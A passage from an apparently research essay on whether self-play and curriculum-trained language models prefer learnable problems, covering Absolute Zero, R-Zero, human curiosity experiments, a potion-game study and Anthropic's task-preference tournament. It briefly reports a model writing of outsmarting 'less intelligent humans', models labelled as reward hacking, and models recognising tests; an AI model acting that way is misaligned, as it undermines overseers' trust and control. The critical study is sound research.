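Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, compared a released 7-billion-parameter model with its base model and found that training had changed about 54% of the parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed about 6% and 2% of the parameters in two other models of the same size. Chae and colleagues suggest that the double role explains the difference. But separate teams trained these models in different ways, and the number of changed parameters is weak evidence of which behaviours changed.

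In R-Zero, the Solver is the model that developers want, and the published test results are for the Solver. Like a model trained with LILO, it has never been rewarded for the difficulty of a problem. Anything learned from the reward for writing problems is in the Challenger, which is a by-product.

Huang and colleagues published their code, but the *R-Zero* project page lists no trained models. The Hugging Face user fiveflow has posted *R-Zero Qwen3-8B-Base*, a model from a separate run that is labelled as unofficial.

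Even the Challenger is an imperfect candidate for a model that seeks learnable problems, because its reward depends on the Solver's answers and not its own. The two models start out identical, but only the Solver is trained to solve problems, so after a few rounds a problem that the Solver gets right half the time may be too hard for the Challenger.

Huang and colleagues also tried R-Zero with one model in both roles. Its average mathematics score peaked at 47.3% after the first round and fell to 45.6% by the third, while the two-model version reached 49.1%. In the first round, 63% of the single model's majority answers were correct, compared with 71% for the two-model version. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model judging its own problems becomes overconfident. Absolute Zero avoids at least the labelling problem, because it uses Python to get the right answers.

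Both designs may therefore remain in use, with separate models where there is no reliable checker. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, again uses a separate proposer and solver that start from the same base model. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver.

### How much the reward changes the writer

About four fifths of Absolute Zero's improvement came without any reward for writing problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 39.8% on tests of coding and mathematics, and training it to both write and solve problems raised this to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve problems and prompted it to write them, it still reached 45.4%. R-Zero depends more on the reward for writing. Roughly two thirds of the Solver's gain in mathematics disappeared when an untrained Challenger wrote the problems.

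Zhao and colleagues found that the proposed programs became more complex and varied during Absolute Zero's training, although the reward formula includes neither property. Chae and colleagues gave 800 output-prediction puzzles from different stages of training to the finished model and its base model. Both solved the later puzzles less often. Both also wrote longer answers to harder puzzles, though the effect was weaker in the base model.

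Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play makes a model sensitive to difficulty, as a model that seeks learnable problems would need to be. A simpler explanation is that a program with more steps takes longer to trace.

The model may have learned to make problems complicated more than to make them learnable. When Zhao and colleagues compared proposed programs with the solver's versions of the same functions, the proposed ones were on average slightly more convoluted. The prompt encourages this by describing the puzzle as an I.Q. test for an unnamed "test subject" and listing difficulty and creativity among the criteria. It leaves out that the test subject is the model itself and that a puzzle nobody solves earns no reward.

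Partway through training, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this output the "uh-oh moment". They saw several worrying outputs from this model and urge oversight of such systems. The context matters here too, because the model was designing a puzzle in answer to a prompt that asked for a hard one. The line shows how far a model may take the role of puzzle-setter, but it is weak evidence about the model's aims in any other setting.

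### A skill in one role or a general preference

After training, such a model could have the skill to write a hard but solvable problem when a user asks for practice. It could also prefer such problems, and pick one when a user offers several and lets it choose. The reward trains the skill directly. For it to produce the preference as well, the training would have to generalize from writing problems to choosing among ready-made ones, and from the puzzle-setting prompt to ordinary conversation.

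That step is smaller than the one LILO would require, because Absolute Zero's training has already reinforced some choices of problem over others, as Jiao and colleagues' training reinforced selfish choices.

But the same weights were also trained to solve problems, and an easy problem earns the most reward for solving. The table shows the total reward Absolute Zero would give a model for writing and then solving each of the three problems on the earlier menu. The last column replaces the writing reward with one that peaks at a success rate of one half.

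| Problem | Success rate | Reward for writing | Average reward for solving | Sum | Sum with a peak at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Hopeless | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Training never adds the two rewards for a single choice, so the sums only show how the two roles' incentives would conflict. A model that applied both habits when choosing from the menu would pick the easy problem under Absolute Zero's actual reward and the medium one under the alternative. A model that treated the menu as a problem-setting task would pick the medium problem under either reward, while one that treated it as the start of a solving task would pick the easy one.

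After training, a problem's difficulty for the model is no longer measured by running eight attempts. The model keeps only what its parameters learned about which puzzles earned rewards. In the released Absolute Zero models, this information may still be fairly accurate, because their solving ability has also not changed since the last update.

Further training, for instance on ordinary mathematics, would probably make many of those puzzles easy for such a model. A model that seeks learnability would then write harder puzzles, while one with a fixed habit would keep writing the same kinds. Researchers could tell which a model does by asking it for puzzles before and after the extra training and measuring its success on them.

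Chae and colleagues used Absolute Zero's code for a controlled comparison, replacing its reward for writing puzzles with R-Zero's formula in a 7-billion-parameter model. Validation accuracy fell by about 2%, and the randomness of the model's outputs hardly changed. They did not report whether the puzzles moved towards a 50% success rate.

Together with Zhao and colleagues' solver-only version, this gives three training methods that all reward solving problems but differ in the reward for writing them. If the writing reward affects which problems a model chooses freely, a model trained with the original formula should tend to choose problems it solves about a quarter of the time, and one trained with the alternative should tend to choose those it solves half the time. The solver-only model should show neither tendency. If all three choose alike, their choices probably come from the base model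 or from practice at solving.

None of these teams reports offering its trained models a choice of problems. The nearest work on behaviour outside the two roles is *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which tests the safety of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models before and after self-play. These tests cover harmful requests and attacks, not which tasks a model picks. No known 2026 study examines how models trained to write their own problems behave when free to choose.

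## What behaviour would show the disposition

The LILO, PAPRIKA and Absolute Zero papers measured how well their finished models solved problems, but not which problems the models would choose. Psychologists have run experiments in which people choose freely among activities, and one experiment included an activity that nobody could learn.

### How people divided their time

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults studied four families of cartoon monsters online. On each turn, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easy family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the medium family, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the hard family, the food depended on a combination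 of two features. In the random family, the computer picked the food at random each time, so practice could not help.

After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants had 250 turns to use as they liked. They earned one dollar whatever their score. Ten and colleagues told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

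| Family | Share of turns, no goal | Share of turns, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 21% |
| Medium | 21% | 19% |
| Hard | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

The people who were trying to learn spent more than a third of their turns on the unlearnable family. So picking an unlearnable item doesn't prove a lack of interest in learning, because the chooser may not have noticed that the item is random. Some people also learned a lot without being asked to. In the group with no goal, 52 of 186 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

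Time shares don't show why people chose as they did, so Ten and colleagues fitted each person's choices to a formula for how attractive a family was at that moment:

U = w₁ · success + w₂ · progress

Success is the share of the person's last 15 guesses in that family that were right. Progress is the absolute difference between the success rates on the first 10 and the last 9 of those guesses. The probability of picking a family is proportional to exp(τU), where τ sets how closely choices follow U.

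The researchers compared formulas using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Choosing at random scores 693. The formula with both terms averaged 492 and beat the single-term formulas for more than 70% of people in each group. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, but individual weights varied widely. Progress therefore seems to affect people's choices, with some people moving towards it and others away from it.

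Of the people who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who were mainly drawn to whatever they got wrong. After about 80 turns, this second group increasingly chose the random family over the hard one.

Poli, Meyer and Mars, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, also found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning quickly there. But researchers disagree about how to measure progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for measuring it as absolute change and call for experiments that distinguish between the competing definitions. Anyone testing a language model should therefore choose the formula before looking at the results.

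### Why a questionnaire is weak evidence

Asking a model whether it likes a challenge would be much easier. In *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models a curiosity questionnaire designed for people, with 24 statements to rate from 1 to 7. One statement, "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn", comes close to describing learnability-seeking. On the four statements about enjoying exploration, people averaged 5.0 and the models averaged between 5.0 and 7.0. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave all four the top rating every time.

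These ratings are hard to interpret because Gemini 2.5 Flash answered related statements less consistently than people do. Its consistency coefficient ranged from 0.29 to 0.61, while people's is above 0.8 on all six parts of the questionnaire. Wang, Jiang and colleagues concluded that they also needed to observe behaviour.

In one behavioural task, a model in an imaginary submarine chooses between a window with a more predictable fish outside and one with a less predictable fish. All the models chose the less predictable fish less often than people did, which is consistent with their lower average self-ratings for thrill-seeking. But the ratings didn't predict how individual models would behave. Llama3-8B and InternLM3-8B rated themselves almost identically on thrill-seeking, at 4.18 and 4.13, yet Llama chose the less predictable fish more often than any other model, while InternLM hardly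 ever chose it.

In another task, the model fills in the missing letters of a word and then decides whether to give up part of a promised bonus to see the answer. The models chose to see it 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 37.8% for people in an earlier study. Wang, Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a stronger desire for knowledge. The prompt's wording suggests another explanation. It includes a warning that the guess may be wrong, and both ways of declining include a claim to know, or perhaps know, the answer, so a model that thinks its guess is wrong can't decline accurately. The bonus also exists only in the prompt, so losing part of it may not be a real cost.

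Broader personality tests have similar problems. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks that measured traits such as risk-taking and honesty. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

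The same team then asked 11 models more specific questions, about their intentions and attitudes towards the exact behaviour that a later task would measure (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). On three of the four tasks, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. But the models could see their own answers while doing the tasks. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, but remained for implicit bias. The team also found that models tend to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it. So asking a model whether it likes challenges, just before it chooses between problems, could create the preference the question was meant to detect.

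### What "learnable" means when the weights are fixed

Participants in the monster experiment got better as they played. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so it's less clear what a learnable problem would be for it.

Such a model can still pick problems with a high p(1−p), although it won't get any lasting benefit from them. It can also learn within a conversation. If it plays the monster game in one long chat, its earlier guesses and their results stay in its context, the text it can read while answering. It can work out the rule from them and succeed more often, even though its weights don't change. When the chat ends, it loses the rule unless it has saved notes that a later chat can read.

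Zhou and colleagues call a problem learnable if further training on it would help. A finished model could at best guess which problems meet this definition.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a system "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through interaction, chooses actions because it expects them to improve the predictions, and keeps the improvement beyond the context window. A model without lasting memory fails this standard whatever it chooses. But the standard concerns how a system works, while learnability-seeking is a pattern of choice that a model could show even if it couldn't learn anything permanently.

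A test needs two formats. Menus of problems, each presented in a new conversation, can show whether a model prefers problems it solves about half the time. One long conversation with feedback can show whether the model's choices follow its own progress.

### Three copies of one model

One way to test where a preference comes from is to start from a checkpoint, a saved state of a model, taken before any reinforcement learning, and train three copies of it:

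- **Uniform copy:** the program draws training problems at random.
- **Curriculum copy:** the program picks problems by p(1−p), as in LILO.
- **Bonus copy:** the program draws problems at random and adds an intrinsic bonus to the reward.

Everything else stays the same, including the pool of problems, the algorithm, the prompts, the reward for right answers and the number of updates. The bonus should reward finding things out, like the one Wan and colleagues gave their dialogue teacher, because it is unclear how a bonus for unusual wording would affect a copy's choices. The pool should include some tutoring conversations as well as mathematics problems, so that the bonus copy has something to find out. All three copies would train on the same conversations, and the curriculum would select only among the mathematics problems.

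Two runs of the same training method can produce somewhat different models, so each method needs several runs, perhaps five. The starting checkpoint should be tested too, since it may already have the preference.

| Which models prefer problems they solve about half the time | Most likely source of the preference |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint and all three copies | Training before the checkpoint |
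| All three copies but not the checkpoint | Reinforcement learning in general |
| Only the curriculum copy | The curriculum |
| Only the bonus copy | The bonus |

If none of them shows the preference, the test may be too weak to detect it. To check this, researchers could give a fourth copy the preference. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a way to do this by training models on stories in which the narration implies that a helper likes or dislikes certain tasks. A model trained on stories about a helper who liked Latin later chose Ancient Greek tasks over zoology tasks 84% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained on stories about a helper who disliked Latin. Neither Ancient Greek nor zoology was in the stories. The fourth copy could be trained on similar stories about a character who likes problems they solve about half the time. If the test can't detect the preference in that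 copy, its failure to find one in the others is weak evidence that they lack it.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of one model that were trained on different sets of tasks, then tested with complete solutions left in their working environment. On a set of computer-terminal tasks, a copy trained on similar tasks came across the solution in 79.7% of runs and opened or used it in 50.3%. A copy trained on a narrower set of everyday tasks came across it in 65.6% of runs and opened or used it in 40.8%. Both copies used a little over 60% of the solutions they came across, so the training seems to have changed how often they found the solution more than whether they used it. A test of whether models choose learnable problems also has to separate finding an option from choosing it, for instance by showing every option in full.

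### A menu of five problems

After training, each copy attempts every candidate problem 64 times, which gives its success rate on each problem to within about six percentage points. The researchers then pick problems with the success rates they want and measure those rates again with new attempts, because some will have been close to the target by luck. They do this separately for each copy, since a problem that one copy solves half the time may be easy for another.

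Each menu lists five problems in random order, matched for topic and length, and the model must choose one and attempt it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues likewise required models to attempt the task they chose, and they estimated and removed the effect of position because several models strongly favoured one position. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, that some models preferred the first goal listed. *Social Priors* (2026) adds the option of declining, which shows whether a model prefers any of the tasks to doing none.

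The table shows how often each of four kinds of chooser would pick each problem, as predicted by Ten and colleagues' choice rule with τ = 4. The attractiveness U of a problem is p for the success-seeker, 1−p for the difficulty-seeker and 4p(1−p) for the learnability-seeker.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | Success-seeker | Lover of difficulty | Learnability-seeker | Indifferent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
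| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 59% | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 26% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10% | 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 4% | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 2% | 59% | 2% | 20% |

A success-seeker chooses problems less often as they get harder, and a lover of difficulty chooses them more often. A learnability-seeker chooses problems of middling difficulty most often, and an indifferent model chooses all difficulties equally often. With 1,000 menus, the standard error of a 20% share is about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these patterns. The menus need to cover the full range of difficulty, because if the only options were problems with success rates of 0.5 and 0.05, a success-seeker and a learnability-seeker would both choose the first.

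Real models may have mixed preferences. Researchers can fit their choices to

U = a · p + b · 4p(1−p)

where a measures the pull of success and b the pull of learnability. If b is positive, the most attractive success rate is ½ + a/(8b), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. A model with a = b would therefore prefer problems it solves about 62% of the time. The test should compare b across the three copies, instead of checking whether each copy's favourite problem has a success rate of exactly one half.

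### Separating the close rivals

A model might pick the problem of medium difficulty because it avoids extremes. To check for this, a test could offer the model five problems that it solves at rates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5. A model that avoids extremes would pick the problem at 0.75, while one that seeks learnable problems would mostly pick the two hardest.

A model might choose problems of medium difficulty because it likes their familiar topics, rather than because it can learn from them. Researchers could train it further on those topics until the problems become easy, then see whether it moves on to harder ones.

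A success-seeker that overestimates its chances, as the models in Barkan and colleagues' tests did, could pick the medium problem by mistake. Researchers should ask each copy to estimate its chances in a separate conversation, so that the question doesn't influence the choice, and check whether these estimates explain the choices better than the measured success rates do.

Suppose the menu also offers a chance to guess a coin flip, which teaches nothing. Its success rate is 0.5, so a model that follows p(1−p) literally would pick the coin flip and the medium problem about 36% of the time each. A model that avoids the coin flip might be able to tell chance from difficulty, or it might just prefer mathematics.

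A text version of the monster game, played in one long conversation, would help separate these explanations because its random family looks just like the others. The success rate on that family stays near 0.5, so a model that follows p(1−p) would keep returning to it. A model that follows progress would try it and leave, although chance swings in its results might occasionally bring it back. The game should end with a surprise test on all four families, as in Molinaro and colleagues' game, because a model can score well during play by repeating the one family it has mastered.

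A test of information-seeking could let the model ask for a fact, at some penalty, either before its answer to a problem is final or afterwards, when the fact can't improve the answer. A model that gathers information only as a means to the task would ask before but not after, while one that seeks information for its own sake would also ask after. PAPRIKA's training would suggest the first pattern.

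To see new facts, the model should have to do something it tends to avoid. Wang and colleagues found that many models avoid long, tedious tasks, so sorting 40 words alphabetically would probably work better than losing imaginary points. The model also needs a neutral way to decline. A control option should require the same task but show the model something it has already read. If the model chooses this option as often as new facts, it is probably just accepting whatever the prompt offers.

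The finished model should face the same menus without the bonus, once without the wording of its training prompts, such as instructions to explore or be curious, and once with it. If the model prefers learnable problems only when the wording is present, it has learned to respond to an instruction, which is weaker than a disposition that holds across situations.

The training prompts should not ask for curiosity. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes experiments in which prompting a model to show a trait during training made the trait weaker when the prompt was absent. In a toy example, a model trained on Spanish answers in capital letters could learn only the Spanish or only the capitals, depending on the training prompt. A bonus copy whose training prompts asked it to be curious might likewise learn less curiosity than one that earned the same bonus without being asked.

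Recent models often recognise when researchers are testing them. Wang and colleagues think this matters less for choices between tasks, because it isn't obvious which choice would look best. It may be more obvious in a menu of tasks of varying difficulty, since people often praise those who take on a reasonable challenge. The menus should therefore look like ordinary requests, such as one from a user who has time for only one of five exercises. All three copies probably start with much the same idea of what looks good, so a difference between their choices is better evidence of an inherited preference than the choices of any one copy.

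## The potion game: which goals models choose for themselves

In a simpler test than the three-copy comparison, Molinaro and colleagues let finished models play a long game with feedback and choose their own goals. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) had designed the game for people, and 175 university students played it online in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*.

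In the later study, five language models each played a text version of the game 50 times. Three were closed models: GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. The others were Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, and Centaur, which researchers trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

### One game

The player is an alchemist who can make six potions. Four of them need two ingredients each, and the other two need four. Each potion has one fixed recipe, in which the order of the ingredients matters. On each trial, the model reads the rules, the list of potions and the results of its earlier trials, then chooses a potion by typing its number.

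Suppose the model picks the yellow potion, which takes two ingredients out of mushrooms, butterfly, horseshoe and frog. It chooses the butterfly, then the frog, and the next prompt shows that the flask remained empty. That rules out one of the 12 possible recipes (four choices for the first ingredient times three for the second). A four-ingredient potion has 24 possible recipes.

The game opens with 12 practice trials, two per potion, in which the computer picks the potion. The player then picks the potion in 144 free trials, split into six blocks of 24. A final test, without feedback, covers each potion four times, along with two new potions whose recipes are the two halves of a four-ingredient recipe. The rules don't mention the test or tell the player to learn every recipe, and success earns no points or money.

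A careful player who never repeats a failed recipe has a 1 in 12 chance on the first try at a two-ingredient potion, 1 in 11 on the second, and so on down to 1 in 2 when two recipes remain. After that, the player knows the recipe and always succeeds. Learnability, p(1−p), therefore starts at 0.08, climbs to 0.25 and drops to zero. A learnability-seeker would work on one potion until it knew the recipe, then move on to another. It would begin with two-ingredient potions, because a first try at a four-ingredient one has only a 1 in 24 chance. It would solve all six potions in at most 96 tries. A player's choices after solving a potion are therefore stronger evidence of learnability-seeking than how often it picks the easy ones.

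### What people did

People chose two-ingredient potions on 61% of their free trials. Random choice would give 67%, because four of the six potions take two ingredients. People therefore leaned slightly towards the harder, four-ingredient potions. They succeeded on 51% of attempts at two-ingredient potions and 33% of attempts at four-ingredient ones.

Ordinary learning progress stays at zero while every attempt fails, so the game's designers also tested "latent" learning progress, which depends on how many of the possible recipes a player has already tried. A formula combining latent progress with the success rate best explained the choices of about 63% of players, compared with 12% for one that used ordinary progress instead. Most people chose potions they were still getting wrong but had nearly worked out, much as a learnability-seeker would.

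After solving all the potions, some people rotated through them to practise. A few stayed with one or two potions they could already make. One of them described the strategy as "I used the one that let me win each time."

### What the models did

The table's variety column gives the entropy of a player's choices, which is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and 1.79 if the player picks all six equally often. All figures are averages.

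| Player | Share of two-ingredient choices | Same potion as on previous trial | Variety | Success on free trials | Test success, known potions | Test success, new potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
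| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Centaur | 0.63 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one two-ingredient potion and then made that potion for the rest of the game. Its median success rate on free trials was 100%, so in many runs it had apparently found the recipe during practice. Its median score on the six known potions in the test was 17%, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 32B behaved similarly. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label seems too strong, because nobody had told the models to aim for anything else, and a few people played the same way.

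Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to one potion, but usually never made it. Random guessing would almost certainly find a recipe in 144 tries, so the model must have kept repeating failed recipes, although its prompt listed every failure. In every run, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Its choosing two-ingredient potions 62% of the time is therefore poor evidence that it prefers easy potions, as the researchers suggest. In most runs the share was close to either 0% or 100%, probably depending on which kind of potion came first.

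Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It learned nearly all the recipes, repeated potions about as often as people did, and sometimes rotated through them. Centaur switched potions more often than people but learned few recipes, although it was trained to behave like people.

### Reasoning, personas and new wording

Molinaro and colleagues then varied the prompt. In one version, they asked three of the models to reason step by step, in at most 100 words, before each answer. In another, they told them to act as a university student taking part in a study for course credit. In a third, they replaced potions and ingredients with acrobatic moves and actions. Each cell below lists the variety of choices, then test success on the known potions.

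| Model | Original prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Student persona | Acrobatics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 / 0.99 | 1.70 / 1.00 | 1.56 / 0.98 | 1.02 / 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.32 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.38 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.23 |

Reasoning made Qwen3 32B's choices noticeably more varied, though still much less varied than people's. With reasoning, GPT-5 got better at making a single potion, succeeding on 99% of its free trials. The persona mainly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which repeated itself less and rotated through the potions more often than people did.

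The acrobatics version raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on free trials from 7% to 45%, but the model still chose the same move as on the previous trial 96% of the time. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 32B still mostly repeated one choice when made-up words such as "dax" and "blicket" replaced the names. Cutting the record of earlier trials to between 12 and 120 entries lowered most models' success but barely changed which potions they chose.

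### GPT-5.4 on the original website

To check whether the text format was responsible, Molinaro and colleagues rebuilt the website that people had used and had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model that can operate a browser, play the game there. The model read the same instructions as people and ran at a medium reasoning setting. It chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time and repeated the previous potion 84% of the time. It succeeded on only 27% of free trials, because it often repeated the same ingredients whether or not they had worked. It scored 18% on the test of the known potions.

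Better reasoning and the original instructions were therefore not enough to make an OpenAI model explore. But the model played in a browser, where a full game takes at least 544 clicks. The researchers capped each run at 500 interactions, so the model had to combine several clicks into one interaction to finish a game, which gave it a practical reason to repeat the same sequence.

### Sticking with an early choice

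Models tend to stick with early choices even when these bring no advantage, so repeating a solved potion may not show a preference for success. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options. When neither option was better, people split their choices about evenly, but the models favoured one early and rarely switched unless the researchers made their output much more random. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two partners. They settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

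Molinaro and colleagues' second experiment measures this persistence with a fishing game that other researchers had designed for people. In each of 300 rounds, the player receives offers of crab, octopus and fish, and adds one of them to a net. The net holds only one kind at a time, so switching empties it. A full net scores a point. The amounts offered drift and sometimes jump, so switching is often the better choice despite the lost catch.

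The researchers estimated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player's threshold would be 0, and a negative threshold means the player switches too readily.

| Player | Advantage needed to switch | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
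| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no score because it switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. The order of the offers changed every round, so this time a preference for the first item on a list can't explain its behaviour. Sticking with a potion it couldn't make therefore looks more like inertia than a preference for success. GPT-5's behaviour could reflect either. This experiment does not test for learnability-seeking, since the player's instructions are to score as many points as possible.

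### What this implies about learnability-seeking

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did the opposite of seeking learnability. They stayed with a potion after solving it, when both its learnability and its learning progress were zero, and mostly ignored potions they hadn't solved. A strong tendency to seek information would also have led them to try those potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's play is consistent with learnability-seeking, but equally consistent with interpreting the game's goal as learning every recipe.

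It is harder to tell from these results whether models inherit a disposition from a curriculum, because the developers of the three closed models have not published the curricula they used. Qwen3 32B is a partial exception. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its developers chose 3,995 problems for the reasoning stage of reinforcement learning, requiring them to be "learnable" for the model at that point and "as challenging as possible". The smaller Qwen3 models learned by imitating larger ones, but the 32B model was one of the teachers.

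So a model whose training problems had passed a learnability filter was among those most likely to stick with an easy potion it had already solved. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models inherit a preference for learnable problems from their training. The developers seem to have applied the filter once, whereas LILO selects problems again before every update. Later training covered more than 20 other kinds of task, and there is no copy of the model trained without the filter for comparison.

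The prompt may also have affected the results. It describes a game "where you create potions" and explains what counts as a correct recipe, so a model could take it as a request to succeed. The instructions for people added that they were welcome to repeat a potion or choose a different one, and that the game would become clearer as they kept trying. GPT-5.4 was given those lines too and still repeated itself, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation. Telling half the runs to learn every recipe, as Ten and colleagues did with half their participants, would show whether the models can explore when asked. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and the 100 words of the step-by-step version are far fewer than such models normally use on a hard problem.

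The predicted choice curves for success-seekers and learnability-seekers require a measured success rate, and the number of ingredients is a poor substitute for one. Once a model has found a four-ingredient recipe, that potion is easier for it than any two-ingredient potion it hasn't solved. Researchers could estimate the success rate better by counting how many recipes a model had ruled out for each potion before each choice. They could then fit the same formulas to models as to people.

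Newer models may behave differently, and some show a liking for harder tasks. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, without a task. The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks, laid out patterns and tested the island's physics. One threw blocks at the same speed from the ground and in mid-air to see which went higher. But each agent started with a file describing it as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, and a program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. The potion game gave models no such description, so the contrast with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could come from the newer model or from the setting. The variety of the agents' activities also doesn't show that they were seeking learnable problems.

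## Task choices of deployed models

The potion game gave models an artificial puzzle with no practical use. Anthropic and Wang et al. offered models the kind of work that users bring them, such as fixing a program or explaining an idea. In the main tests, the model had to do the task it chose. These choices show revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a model chooses and does, as opposed to stated preferences, which the model reports when asked.

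### Ranking 3,600 tasks

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a long report on how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited set of partners in April 2026, describes a tournament between tasks. Anthropic had a language model write the tasks and filtered them for realism, which left 3,600. Of these, 3,170 resemble everyday requests, such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 are less usual and include harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choice.

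In each trial, the model saw two tasks, read that the choice was entirely up to it, and had to complete the one it preferred. A 50-round Swiss-system tournament ranked the tasks, pairing those with similar records in each round. If every task played in every round, the ranking is based on 90,000 choices, compared with about 6.5 million possible pairs.

Anthropic turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In its standard form, the probability that the model picks task A over task B is

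1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A task with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. The ratings are only relative. A model that disliked every task would still produce a ranking, because it had to pick one of the two.

A language model then scored each task on seven scales, including helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty and agency. The difficulty scale runs from 0, for a lookup or a one-word answer, to 10, for research-level work. Anthropic correlated these scores with the ratings. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. The correlation with difficulty seemed to grow as models became more capable, and it was higher for Mythos Preview than for any earlier Claude model in the comparison. Mythos Preview was also the only model whose preferences had a statistically significant positive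 correlation with agency.

### Difficulty or novelty

Tasks judged more difficult also tended to be judged more novel (a correlation of 0.76) and more complex (0.83), so the model's apparent preference for hard problems may come from those other qualities. If a model's ratings depended only on novelty, and correlated with it at 0.5, they would still correlate with difficulty at about 0.38 (0.5 × 0.76). Anthropic cautiously interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones.

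A follow-up experiment suggests that Mythos Preview prefers novel and complex tasks. The model had a surprising preference for inventing languages. It preferred the tasks just as strongly when the researchers replaced languages with new kinds of music, mathematics or ecological systems, but much less when they reduced the language task to making a simple vocabulary list. In another example, the model chose to develop an art experience about an animal's sensory world over a cheap water filter, though it acknowledged that the filter was more useful.

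Many of the top-rated tasks have no success rate p. In one, a worried pet owner wants help understanding an old dog's blood tests. In another, a drug company employee has evidence that a vice-president under-reported problems in a trial, and wants an ethical analysis of whether to expose it. Until someone grades answers to these tasks, which could be done with a rubric, p and p(1−p) are undefined and we can't tell whether the tasks are learnable for the model.

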